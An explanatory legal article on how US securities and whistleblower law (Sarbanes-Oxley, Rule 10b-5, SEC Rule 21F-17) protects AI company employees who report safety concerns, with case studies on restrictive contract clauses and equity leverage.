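# Legal Protection for Employees Who Report AI Safety Concerns: SEC Whistleblower Rules, Award Waivers and Retaliation

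## How whistleblower law works and what AI employees sign

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who discloses wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone able to act on it. The US Congress has put whistleblower protections into more than fifty statutes rather than a single law, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Many of these statutes cover only one industry or subject. Railway workers and food plant workers have their own, but employees of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) do not. A bill to cover them, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

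The federal protection AI employees have comes mostly from securities law, the rules on stocks and other investments, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. Congress wrote those rules to protect investors, so they apply to a report about a dangerous AI system only if the report concerns investors' interests in some way.

### At-will employment

In every US state except Montana, employment is "at will" by default. An employer may dismiss an employee at any time, without notice or a reason, and the employee may quit on the same terms. Defenders of the rule, such as the legal scholar Richard Epstein, argue that this symmetry is fair and efficient. Ali (2026) replies in *Filling in the Gap* that many workers live paycheck to paycheck, so the freedom to quit is worth much less to them than the freedom to dismiss is to the employer. Contracts can change the rule, but US companies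 typically negotiate individual agreements only with high-level employees, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Union contracts usually require a good reason for dismissal, but they now cover few American workers.

A worker fired for reporting a danger therefore cannot win a lawsuit by showing that the employer's reason was bad. She has to find a rule that prohibits firing someone for that reason. Congress passed an early rule of this kind in 1964, when it outlawed employment decisions based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Later statutes added age, disability and, in some settings, whistleblowing.

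Judges have also made exceptions, the most important of which is wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. It dates from a 1959 California case. The Teamsters union ordered an employee, Peter Petermann, to lie to a state legislative committee and fired him when he refused. Lying to the committee was a crime, and the court held that firing someone for refusing to commit it violated the state's public policy. By October 2000, courts in 43 states had accepted some form of the exception (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001). Most states with the exception require the worker to show a well-defined public policy and to fit one of four categories: refusing to break the law, performing an important public obligation, exercising a statutory right, or whistleblowing.

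The public-policy exception is weaker than that last category suggests. Many courts find a "public policy" only where a statute or constitution already forbids the conduct that the worker reported. Most state whistleblower statutes have a similar limit, since they protect workers only if the conduct was illegal or they reasonably believed it was. Ali describes how a Georgia hospital fired Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse, after she told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible. She lost under the state's whistleblower statute because no Georgia law made understaffing a crime, and Georgia does not recognise the public-policy exception at all. Two dental workers in Ohio who reported an apparently intoxicated dentist also lost under their state's statute, but Ohio recognises the exception, and the court let their public-policy claim go forward.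 The outcome for someone who reports a danger that is legal can therefore depend on her state, and even a lawyer often cannot predict it.

Few laws yet govern the AI risks that worry safety researchers. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concern them are not yet regulated (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

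A dispute at OpenAI shows how at-will employment works in practice. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that it put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was the safety concerns he had been raising. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The public accounts do not settle who is right. But if the three were at-will employees, OpenAI did not owe them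 a reason, and its motive matters legally only if a statute or doctrine makes one of the alleged motives unlawful.

### Four questions to ask of any whistleblower statute

Whether a given statute helps a given worker depends on four things: the subject of the report, the employer, the recipient and the remedy.

Whether the law protects a worker depends partly on what the worker reported. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports of a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, but not reports of dangers that are legal. Illinois also protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. A federal statute for government workers uses a similar standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protection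 is generally stronger in the public sector than in the private sector, where most large AI models are built.

An employee's protection depends partly on her employer, because most federal whistleblower statutes cover a particular industry or kind of company. A railway safety statute does not protect a software engineer, however serious her report. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to employers generally, but it protects complaints to OSHA, the workplace-safety agency.

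The recipient is the person or body the worker told. California's statute protects reports to a government agency or within the company, but not reports of the same facts to a newspaper. Lawyers call a disclosure *protected* only when both its subject and its recipient fit the statute.

The remedy is what the worker gets if the employer punishes her anyway. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, describes the usual process, in which the worker files a complaint with an agency or sues, seeking money or her old job back. Separately from these remedies, a few statutes pay people whose information proves valuable to the government.

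### Three devices in securities law

Securities law supports whistleblowers in three separate ways, one of which is payment. People often refer to all three as "SEC whistleblower protection", which causes a good deal of confusion.

If a person's information leads to an SEC case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays that person an award of 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Bullock and Arnold put the total at more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people between 2012 and mid-2025, or about $5 million each on average. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) records that the SEC reported $600 million in awards in 2023 alone. An award depends on the SEC bringing a successful case, which most tips do not lead to, and it does not protect an employee from retaliation or restore a lost job.

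SEC Rule 21F-17(a) also bars anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule applies to what companies write into contracts and policies, and the SEC enforces it against the company.

Finally, two overlapping federal laws give whistleblowers a remedy for retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies, and of their contractors, who report certain frauds. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also created the whistleblower awards, added a second remedy with its own conditions.

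A retaliation claim, a whistleblower award and an SEC case over a restrictive contract can each arise without the others. An accountant at a public company who is fired for reporting a fraud to her manager may have a retaliation claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, but she can't receive an award because she gave the SEC no information. A supplier who sends the SEC a decisive tip about a customer may collect an award even though his job was never at risk. If an engineer signs a contract that bars her from contacting the SEC, the SEC can bring a case against her employer over that clause, even if she never has anything to report and has not suffered retaliation.

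*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) also treats rewards and a ban on retaliation as separate measures, and recommends both in its proposed programme for AI. It suggests that some people, such as auditors, may not need a reward because they already have strong incentives to report.

### The papers an AI employee signs

An employee's legal position depends on both the statutes and the agreements she has signed. American law generally lets competent adults sign away rights unless doing so would violate an important public policy.

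The first document employees sign usually comes with the job offer. It is a confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement or NDA, which forbids them to share the company's confidential information outside it. Companies have an interest in this because an employee who leaves with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or its training methods could give a competitor the results of years of work. Trade-secret law protects the same interest, with or without a contract. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

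A non-disparagement promise is broader than a confidentiality promise in one respect, because it covers opinion as well as secrets. A former employee may breach it by criticising the company, even if the criticism is based on facts published in a newspaper.

Both promises can reappear in a separation agreement, the contract a company offers a departing employee. The company usually provides severance pay or some other benefit in return for a release of legal claims and a promise of silence. The timing favours the company because the employee is about to lose her salary and may have only days to decide.

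It is uncertain how far courts would enforce these agreements against a genuine whistleblower. They sometimes refuse on public policy grounds. But LawAI argues that an agreement can deter people even if a court might well strike it down. This seems right, because an employee has to decide whether to speak before any judge has ruled, and she would have to pay for the lawsuit. A company can remove some of that doubt by including a carve-out, a sentence stating that nothing in the contract limits reports to government agencies. Senator Chuck Grassley's office (2025) said that some AI companies' severance agreements and NDAs were discouraging current and former employees from disclosing information to the federal government, and the senator said that AI whistleblowers had come to him. He did not name the companies.

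### Why private-company equity gives the employer leverage

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, or ownership of the company. This may be shares, options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) or restricted stock units (promises to deliver shares later). Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's brochure for Anthropic employees, warns that these look alike on paper but are taxed differently and can be turned into cash at different times. Equity normally vests, meaning employees earn it in instalments by staying at the company. Those who leave or lose their jobs ordinarily forfeit whatever has not vested.

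An employee owns her vested equity, but it is hard to turn into cash while the company is private. She cannot sell it on a stock exchange, and the company controls private sales. OpenAI (2025) states that nobody may transfer its equity without its written consent and that any attempt to do so is void. The rule also covers pledges, so an employee cannot freely borrow against her shares. Anthropic (2026) had a similar rule before it listed on the stock market, requiring approval from its board of directors. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that most startups require board approval for transfers of common stock, often with a right for the company to buy the shares first.

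An employee with valuable equity may still need her employer's permission to sell any of it, perhaps years after leaving. The company may be able to put pressure on her without suing, by withholding consent to a sale or, if the equity terms allow it, by requiring her to sign a document to keep her shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by declining to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

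The sums have since grown. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million a person, though the average is a poor guide to what a recent hire holds. Holdings of this size can keep people quiet even without a threat. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers when the whole staff benefits from a model's release or a rise in the company's market value.

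A stock-market listing reduces an employer's control over vested shares, though not immediately. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). After the waiting period, a shareholder can ordinarily sell on the exchange without the board's approval. Unvested equity still depends on keeping the job. OpenAI was still private at the start of December 2026 and expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

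Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* points out that skilled AI researchers have leverage because they are so scarce that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen threatened to leave. Federal labour law also protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, even without a formal union. The argument is plausible for groups but offers much less to someone who finds and reports a problem alone. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers also suggests that scarcity does not protect small numbers of researchers.

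### An example: the skipped test

Suppose a researcher works at a privately held AI company. The company's published safety policy commits it to testing, before each release, whether the new model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. The researcher learns that the company released its latest model without running this test, and nobody outside the company knows. The model may be harmless, but nobody can tell without the test. She signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined, and much of her wealth is in vested shares that she cannot sell without the company's consent.

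Policies of this kind are no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. Bullock and Arnold discuss a more extreme hypothetical, in which a company runs a test, finds that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the results in public. Writing in 2025, they thought it "highly uncertain" whether even this company had broken the law. It is probably harder to show that a company broke the law by skipping a promised test, because it has hidden no alarming result and may have made no false statement apart from the promise itself.

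The researcher's legal position depends on the same four questions:

- Subject: is the skipped test only a safety concern, or is it also a violation of some law, such as a fraud on the people who invested in the company?
- Employer: does the statute she would rely on reach a company whose shares do not trade on any exchange?
- Recipient: does it matter whether she tells her manager, the SEC, a California agency or a journalist, and whom she tells first?
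- Remedy: if the company dismisses her or blocks the sale of her shares, can she recover her job, her lost pay or the value of the equity, and could she collect an award even if it does neither?

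## When an AI safety concern counts as a report of a securities violation

Securities law protects people who report fraud on investors, and a danger to the public is not in itself fraud. Suppose an engineer tells her manager that a new model could help someone attack a power grid. She has reported a danger, but no securities rule forbids a company from building a dangerous product. She would be reporting a possible fraud if she said that the company had told investors the model could not do this, although its own tests showed that it could.

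### The six categories and Rule 10b-5

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an employee who reports conduct that she "reasonably believes" violates one of six categories of law. The text, in the US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, gives four of them only as section numbers, which the US Code's *Mail Fraud and Other Fraud Offenses* (2018) matches to names:

- mail fraud (section 1341, "Frauds and swindles")
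- fraud by wire, radio or television (section 1343)
- bank fraud (section 1344)
- securities and commodities fraud (section 1348)
- any rule or regulation of the SEC
- any federal law relating to fraud against shareholders

Courts hold employees to this list. Judge Lynch (2022), writing for a federal appeals court in a case against the gun maker Smith & Wesson, treated it as a limit on what the Act protects. Another appeals court, in an opinion that FindLaw reproduces, required an employee named Bhandari to show that she had reported conduct in one of "six enumerated categories", and ruled against her. By her account, her employer wanted her to answer questions about its 2012 taxes using only what she had known before she discovered that a licence was undervalued. She refused, and the company fired her the next day.

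Most AI safety reports would have to rest on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule, which forbids deception in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. A company violates the rule by making a false statement of material fact, or by omitting a material fact whose absence makes its statements misleading. A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when making an investment decision. The speaker must also have intended to deceive or have been extremely reckless about the truth, although the SEC can bring some fraud cases under related provisions by proving only negligence.

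A safety concern can also be protected as a report of wire fraud, which may not have to involve investors. Wire fraud covers schemes to cheat anyone out of money or property by electronic communication, so an AI company might commit it by lying to a hospital about its safety tests to win a contract. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in Sarbanes-Oxley cases, accepted that a report of mail or wire fraud need not concern shareholders, but not every court has agreed. Most safety concerns don't qualify as wire fraud because they don't involve someone lying to get money or property.

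### From a danger to a misstatement

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), is the best-known person to have reported a danger as a fraud on investors. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published a series of articles based on internal documents she had taken. On 4 October, CBS News disclosed that she had also filed eight complaints with the SEC alleging that the company had misled the public and investors, according to *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by BLB&G, a law firm that represents investors. Much of her material concerned hate speech and the mental health of teenagers, which securities law does not regulate, so her complaints focused on the difference between what the company knew about these harms and what it had said publicly.

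An AI employee can make the same argument. It has four premises:

1. The company made a specific statement about safety.
2. The statement was false, or it misled people because of what it left out.
3. A reasonable investor would have considered it important.
4. The employee reasonably believed all of this when she made her report.

The best public test of the argument is a lawsuit that Meta's investors based on Haugen's disclosures. They challenged 60 statements by the company and its executives. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the investors had adequately alleged that about a quarter of the statements were false or misleading. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reported that claims about Instagram's effect on young people and about whether Meta applied its content rules consistently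 survived the motion.

The ruling helps distinguish strong safety statements from weak ones, but it did not establish that Meta had deceived anyone, because at that stage a judge takes the investors' factual allegations as true. Investors must also include far more detail in their complaint than most plaintiffs, so some of the claims that failed might have been enough for an employee who had to show only a reasonable belief.

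### Vague and aspirational wording

Companies usually reply that their statement was too vague for anyone to rely on. Courts call such statements *puffery*, and much of what companies publish about safety is puffery. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim over a statement by Meta's finance chief that the company did more than anyone else in the industry on "safety and security", and another over a statement about taking "significant steps" against misinformation. At that stage, the court let claims proceed over Meta's statements that it removed all content that broke its rules and judged everyone by the same rules, because a person could check whether those statements were true.

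In an earlier case against Yahoo, which the judge cited, the company's statement that protecting its systems and its users' information was "paramount" was puffery, but its statement that it had safeguards complying with federal regulations was not, because whether it had them was a matter of fact.

AI companies publish both puffery and statements that people can verify. "We take safety extremely seriously" would almost certainly be puffery, while people can verify a commitment to run a named test before each release. Many statements fall in between. Meta had written that it would "strive" to enforce its policies evenly, and the judge considered this a vague aspiration. An AI company that says it "aims" to test its models has probably promised less than one that says it tests them.

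Opinions are also hard to challenge, because investors must show both that the opinion was wrong and that the speaker did not believe it. But a statement of fact doesn't become an opinion just because its subject is uncertain. When the head of Instagram described research on teenage girls' mental health as "bi-directional", with small positive and small negative effects, the judge treated this as a statement of fact about what the research had found. A judge would probably treat an AI company's statement that its tests found no serious risk the same way.

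Where the statement appeared matters less. Meta argued that blog posts, interviews and an executive's personal Instagram posts were not made in connection with the sale of shares, but the judge declined to dismiss the claims on that ground. She did reject a claim about an answer Meta had given its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, partly because nobody had alleged that the answer was meant to influence investors. A statement in an AI company's safety policy or in the report it publishes with a new model could therefore count, but one made privately to an outside evaluator might not.

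### Promises, silence and proof that a statement was false

A safety policy consists largely of promises about the future, and a company that breaks a promise did not necessarily lie when it made it. For example, it may have meant to test every model and later changed its mind under pressure. Congress has also given companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans, if they come with meaningful warnings or if the speaker did not know they were false.

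The safe harbour applies only in private lawsuits, not in cases brought by the SEC, and only to companies that already file public reports. A private company raising money cannot use it, nor can a company making its first public offering. It can cover a promise such as "We will test each model before release", but not a statement about the present or the past, such as "we tested this model in line with our policy". The employee's case is much stronger if she can find a statement in which the company claimed to have followed its testing policy after it had skipped the test.

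She also needs evidence that contradicts that particular sentence. Many of the claims against Meta failed because they lacked it. The head of Instagram had said there was "little existing research" on whether social media was good for children under 13. The investors cited Meta's extensive research on teenagers, but they had not alleged that it had studied younger children, so nothing they cited contradicted him. Similarly, internal reports from 2017 to 2019 did not show that statements about Facebook's algorithm were false in 2021. If an AI company claims that its model passed a biological-weapons test, evidence that the company skipped the cyberattack test doesn't show that the claim is false.

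The investors were also quoting newspaper articles that quoted internal documents. For most statements about Meta's content rules, they could not identify who had written or received the documents, though an employee often could. The court cited a rule that the most direct proof of a false statement is a contemporaneous report, available to the speaker, that contradicts it, and an employee who works on safety testing may have written such a report.

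A company's silence is a bigger obstacle. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the courts that bind it have refused to read Rule 10b-5 as requiring complete disclosure, since a company could always have disclosed more. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission violates the part of the rule that covers misstatements only if it makes something the company did state misleading. In the Meta case, investors alleged that the company had advertised measures to improve users' wellbeing after concluding internally that they did not work. The judge let those claims proceed, even though Meta may have consulted experts, as it had stated.

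### Whether investors would care

A company can argue that its safety statements are immaterial, even if they are clear and false. Investors buy shares to make money, and some might welcome a skipped safety test because it saves time. The company can also argue that the statements are addressed to the public and to governments rather than to people deciding what its shares are worth.

An AI company whose model contributed to a disaster could lose customers, face lawsuits and provoke new regulation. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude together, so a small chance of something that would ruin the company can be material. I don't expect this argument to succeed in every case.

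Judges are also reluctant to settle the question of materiality early. In the Meta case, the court would not rule as a matter of law that investors ignored what executives wrote on social media, because materiality is normally for a jury to decide. The law firm BLB&G claims that Meta's share price "declined precipitously" after the disclosures by Haugen and others. That is some evidence that investors cared, but the firm has an interest in the answer, and share prices fall for many reasons.

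In a related suit, investors alleged that Block, the parent company of the payment service Cash App, had made false statements about Cash App's compliance programme. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let the suit go forward. A compliance programme resembles a safety policy in that both describe how a company prevents harm and lawbreaking. But the investors linked Block's failures to a series of enforcement actions, and an AI company employee who reports a skipped test before anything has gone wrong cannot point to any such consequence.

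A company might also object that no investor relied on the statement. That objection can defeat a private lawsuit, in which investors must show reliance and a resulting loss. The SEC doesn't have to prove either one, and neither does an employee claiming protection under section 806, because her claim depends on what she reasonably believed.

### Reasonable belief and the WhatsApp case

An employee had a reasonable belief if she actually believed that the company was violating one of the listed laws, and a reasonable person with her training, experience and knowledge of the facts could have believed it too. She can still be protected if she was wrong. Tribunals have disagreed about how closely her report must match the legal elements of fraud. In *Sylvester*, the Administrative Review Board did not require an employee to establish each element, but a judge may still look for facts that point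 to fraud rather than bad management.

Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta shows how difficult this can be for a technical employee. Baig became head of security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*, summarises his allegations. Soon after he arrived, a security exercise showed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could take it without leaving a trace. In October 2022 he presented six failures to WhatsApp's leaders:

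- WhatsApp had no full list of the user data it collected.
- It had no full list of the systems that stored the data.
- About 1,500 engineers could see the data without a business reason.
- Nobody monitored who looked at it.
- The company could not reliably detect breaches.
- Attackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day.

Baig alleges that he told the leaders these failures violated a 2020 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and "potentially constituted securities fraud". Another violation could have mattered to investors because it could have been expensive. The FTC's case had already cost the company a $5 billion penalty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*. Baig later wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he had gone to the SEC. Meta fired him soon afterwards, and he sued in September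 2025 (Baig, 2025, *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*). Meta denies retaliating against him.

The Labor Department, which receives Sarbanes-Oxley complaints first, had already found against him. In a letter quoted by CyberScoop, the department concluded that his reports were probably not "objectively reasonable" as reports of a violation covered by the Act. It also found that the reports were probably not linked to how Meta treated him, largely because the company had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour.

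In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed his suit but allowed him to try again. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules or facts bearing on the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). His reports also did not relate to internal accounting controls, another subject of SEC rules, according to Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026). A breach of an FTC order is not one of the six categories.

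Baig amended his complaint, and in September 2026 the court cut parts of the suit but found he had plausibly alleged that he made protected reports of SEC rule violations by Meta (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). Meta then asked for a permanent dismissal, arguing that he was repeating theories the court had rejected and had not shown that the managers responsible knew of his reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On 27 November the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the claim, finding that Baig had plausibly alleged they knew or suspected he had accused Meta of misleading investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

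The November ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether Baig's account is true. His reports to Meta had not changed since March, so the outcome seems to have changed because of how his lawyers connected those reports to what Meta had told investors. Using the words "securities fraud" was not enough. An AI researcher would be in a stronger position if her original report identified the company's statement, the facts that contradict it and why investors would care, because her lawyers would not have to reconstruct the connection years later.

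### Private companies and the SEC's AI cases

A company that sells its shares privately avoids most of the SEC's registration and reporting requirements, but not the rules against fraud. Rule 10b-5 covers the purchase or sale of any security, whether or not it trades on an exchange. An AI start-up sells securities every time it raises money from a venture fund, and it can commit fraud in a slide presentation that the public never sees. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, and its founder Elizabeth Holmes with raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors about what its technology could do. The fact that the fraud rules apply to a private company does not settle whether section 806 protects its employees.

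The SEC has applied the fraud rules to false claims about AI several times. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use clients' data in AI-driven investing when it had not, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC brought both cases under the law governing investment advisers rather than Rule 10b-5. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company formerly listed on a stock exchange. Presto had claimed that its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, although most orders still needed human help.

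Nate, a private company with a shopping app, is a closer comparison for an AI start-up. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers completed them by hand.

All four cases support the view that a false description of an AI system can deceive investors, including investors in a private company, but none concerned safety. An AI product that doesn't work is plainly worth less than investors paid. A product with a false safety claim may still work very well, and the harm to investors then depends on an accident or scandal that may never happen.

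### The skipped test, with two variations

The researcher whose company skipped its cyberattack test can point to a specific statement, because the company's published policy commits it to running that test before each release. But the policy is a promise, and the company may have meant to keep it. She has a much better case if the company later told investors that it follows its policy, or published a report implying that it had tested the new model. She may not know what executives told investors, though, because the people who know about a skipped test often do not attend the meetings where the company raises money. If she guesses what was said there, her belief that the company broke securities law is easier to attack as unreasonable.

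Now suppose the researcher discovers that the model can do something harmful, and the company has never made any statement about that danger in a policy or investor document, or anywhere else. Rule 10b-5 will usually not help her, because the company has made no statement that its silence could make misleading. A broader claim, such as "our evaluations found no serious risks", could change this. A stock-market listing could also change it, since SEC rules require public companies to disclose the main risks of investing in them, and a breach of those rules is in one of the six categories. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes a Microsoft engineer who told the FTC and the company's board in 2024 that its image generator was producing violent content. The paper describes a report of harmful output and mentions no statement to investors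 that the output contradicted.

Finally, suppose the company told investors that it had released the model without the cyberattack test and did not know what the model could do. The public is in as much danger as before, but no one has deceived the investors, so the researcher has no fraud to report. She would need a statute that protects reports of public danger, as some state laws do.

The disclosure must be honest about what has already happened. Investors in Facebook, now Meta, brought a separate suit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that harvested users' data. According to their lawyers at BLB&G, Facebook described the misuse of data by outsiders as a hypothetical risk when it knew it had already happened. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed some of the claims to proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants'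 Motion to Dismiss* (2026), as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors' Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit* (2026) reported. By the same reasoning, an AI company that warns investors it "may not always complete" its safety tests could mislead them if it has already skipped one.

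## Contract clauses that require company consent or notice before contacting the SEC

An employee who finds a possible fraud on investors may have signed a contract that appears to forbid her from reporting it. For example, the contract may require her to get the company's approval before disclosing information to outsiders, or to tell the company if a government agency contacts her. The SEC treats many such clauses as violations of Rule 21F-17(a), which took effect in August 2011. It can bring a case over the clause alone, without showing that the company defrauded anyone.

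### The words of the rule

Under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, published in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), no person may "take any action to impede an individual" from communicating "directly with the ...". The rule gives one example of a forbidden action, "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" over such a communication.

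The rule's phrase "no person" covers more than employers and public companies. The SEC has used the rule against a privately owned investment firm and an individual executive at a start-up, so an AI company can't avoid it by staying private. The rule also protects people who aren't employees. Bishop's *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* describes settlements with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had hindered their own clients from contacting the SEC.

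"Any action" covers signed contracts, but it can also include a lawsuit, a staff handbook policy or a form that an investigator hands to a witness. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023) warns that spoken statements and conduct can also bring a company under scrutiny.

The rule does not define "impede," its most disputed word. The SEC has applied the word to clauses that forbid contact with its staff, to clauses that make contact riskier or less private, and once to an executive's response to an employee who had raised concerns.

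"Communicating directly" means the employee does not have to go through her manager or the company's lawyers. If she contacts the SEC first, a companion provision lets SEC staff speak to her without the consent of her company's lawyers. But the rule protects only communication with SEC staff, so it gives her no right to speak to a journalist, an outside safety evaluator or a different agency.

The employee doesn't have to be right about the violation, because the rule covers a "possible" one and its text does not contain the reasonable-belief test of section 806. But the possible violation must be of securities law, so the rule doesn't cover a report of a danger that involves no deception of investors. This limit matters less when the SEC is judging a contract. A clause that forbids all outside disclosures also forbids reports of securities fraud, so the SEC can act against it even if employees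 only want to report a dangerous model.

The rule exempts some agreements that protect information about a client's legal representation, so a company can still hold its own lawyers to many of their confidentiality duties. The rule also allows ordinary confidentiality agreements, as Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said in an April 2015 speech cited in Zuckerman Law's *SEC Issues Landmark Order Barring Gag Clauses*. A company may forbid an engineer to give model weights to a competitor, but it violates the rule if the wording also bars her from taking evidence of fraud to the SEC.

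### Prior approval

The SEC's first case over a restrictive clause was against KBR, a Houston engineering contractor. In internal investigations of complaints, KBR had witnesses sign a form at the start of the interview. They agreed not to discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and accepted that KBR could dismiss them for breaking this agreement. Some of the complaints alleged securities violations, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015). KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to try to reach the US employees who had signed the form since August 2011, to tell them that they did not need permission before contacting the SEC.

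KBR's form did not mention the SEC or any other agency, but it violated the rule because its general wording included them. When a witness needs approval to speak, the department that decides works for the company she would be reporting. Even if it always gave approval, she would have to reveal her plans in order to ask. A 2024 complaint to the SEC alleged that OpenAI's agreements contained a consent requirement of this kind.

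### Notice to the company

A notice clause lets an employee speak to the government but requires her to tell the company about it. The video game publisher Activision Blizzard used one in separation agreements between 2016 and 2021. In February 2023, the SEC announced that the clause had violated the rule by requiring former employees to tell the company about requests for information. The clause gave them one business day to do so, according to the wording quoted in Commissioner Hester Peirce's (2023) dissent, *The SEC Levels Up*.

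Activision paid $35 million in a settlement that covered both the notice clause and a finding that the company had no proper system for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct and passing them to the people who wrote its disclosures to investors.

Peirce argued that the clause did not impede anyone because it regulated what former employees told the company, not what they told the SEC, and did not forbid them to start or continue a conversation with the agency. The agreement also stated that nothing in it prevented them from communicating with government bodies, including the SEC.

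Peirce's reading of the clause is fair, but it leaves out the value of confidentiality. Congress gave SEC whistleblowers confidentiality as well as awards, and a former employee who must tell the company about an SEC inquiry within a day loses much of it. She may still depend on the company for a reference or, if it is a private AI company, for consent to sell her shares. Peirce's argument is stronger on the clause's scope. The clause covered a "disclosure obligation or request", so it applied most clearly to people the SEC had approached and perhaps not to someone who volunteered a tip.

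### A statement that the employee has filed no complaint

Some separation agreements require departing employees to confirm that they have not complained to the government. From 2011 to 2022, CBRE, a commercial property company, gave separation pay only to employees who stated that they had "not filed any complaint or charges against CBRE" (SEC order, quoted in The National Law Review). The SEC (2023) found that this condition impeded potential whistleblowers, and CBRE paid $375,000.

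In January 2025 the SEC found a similar violation at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm whose separation agreements required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties, but most of the SEC's case concerned the firm's failure to fix known weaknesses in the computer models it used to invest clients' money. As with Activision, the total therefore gives little indication of how much the firm paid for the clause itself.

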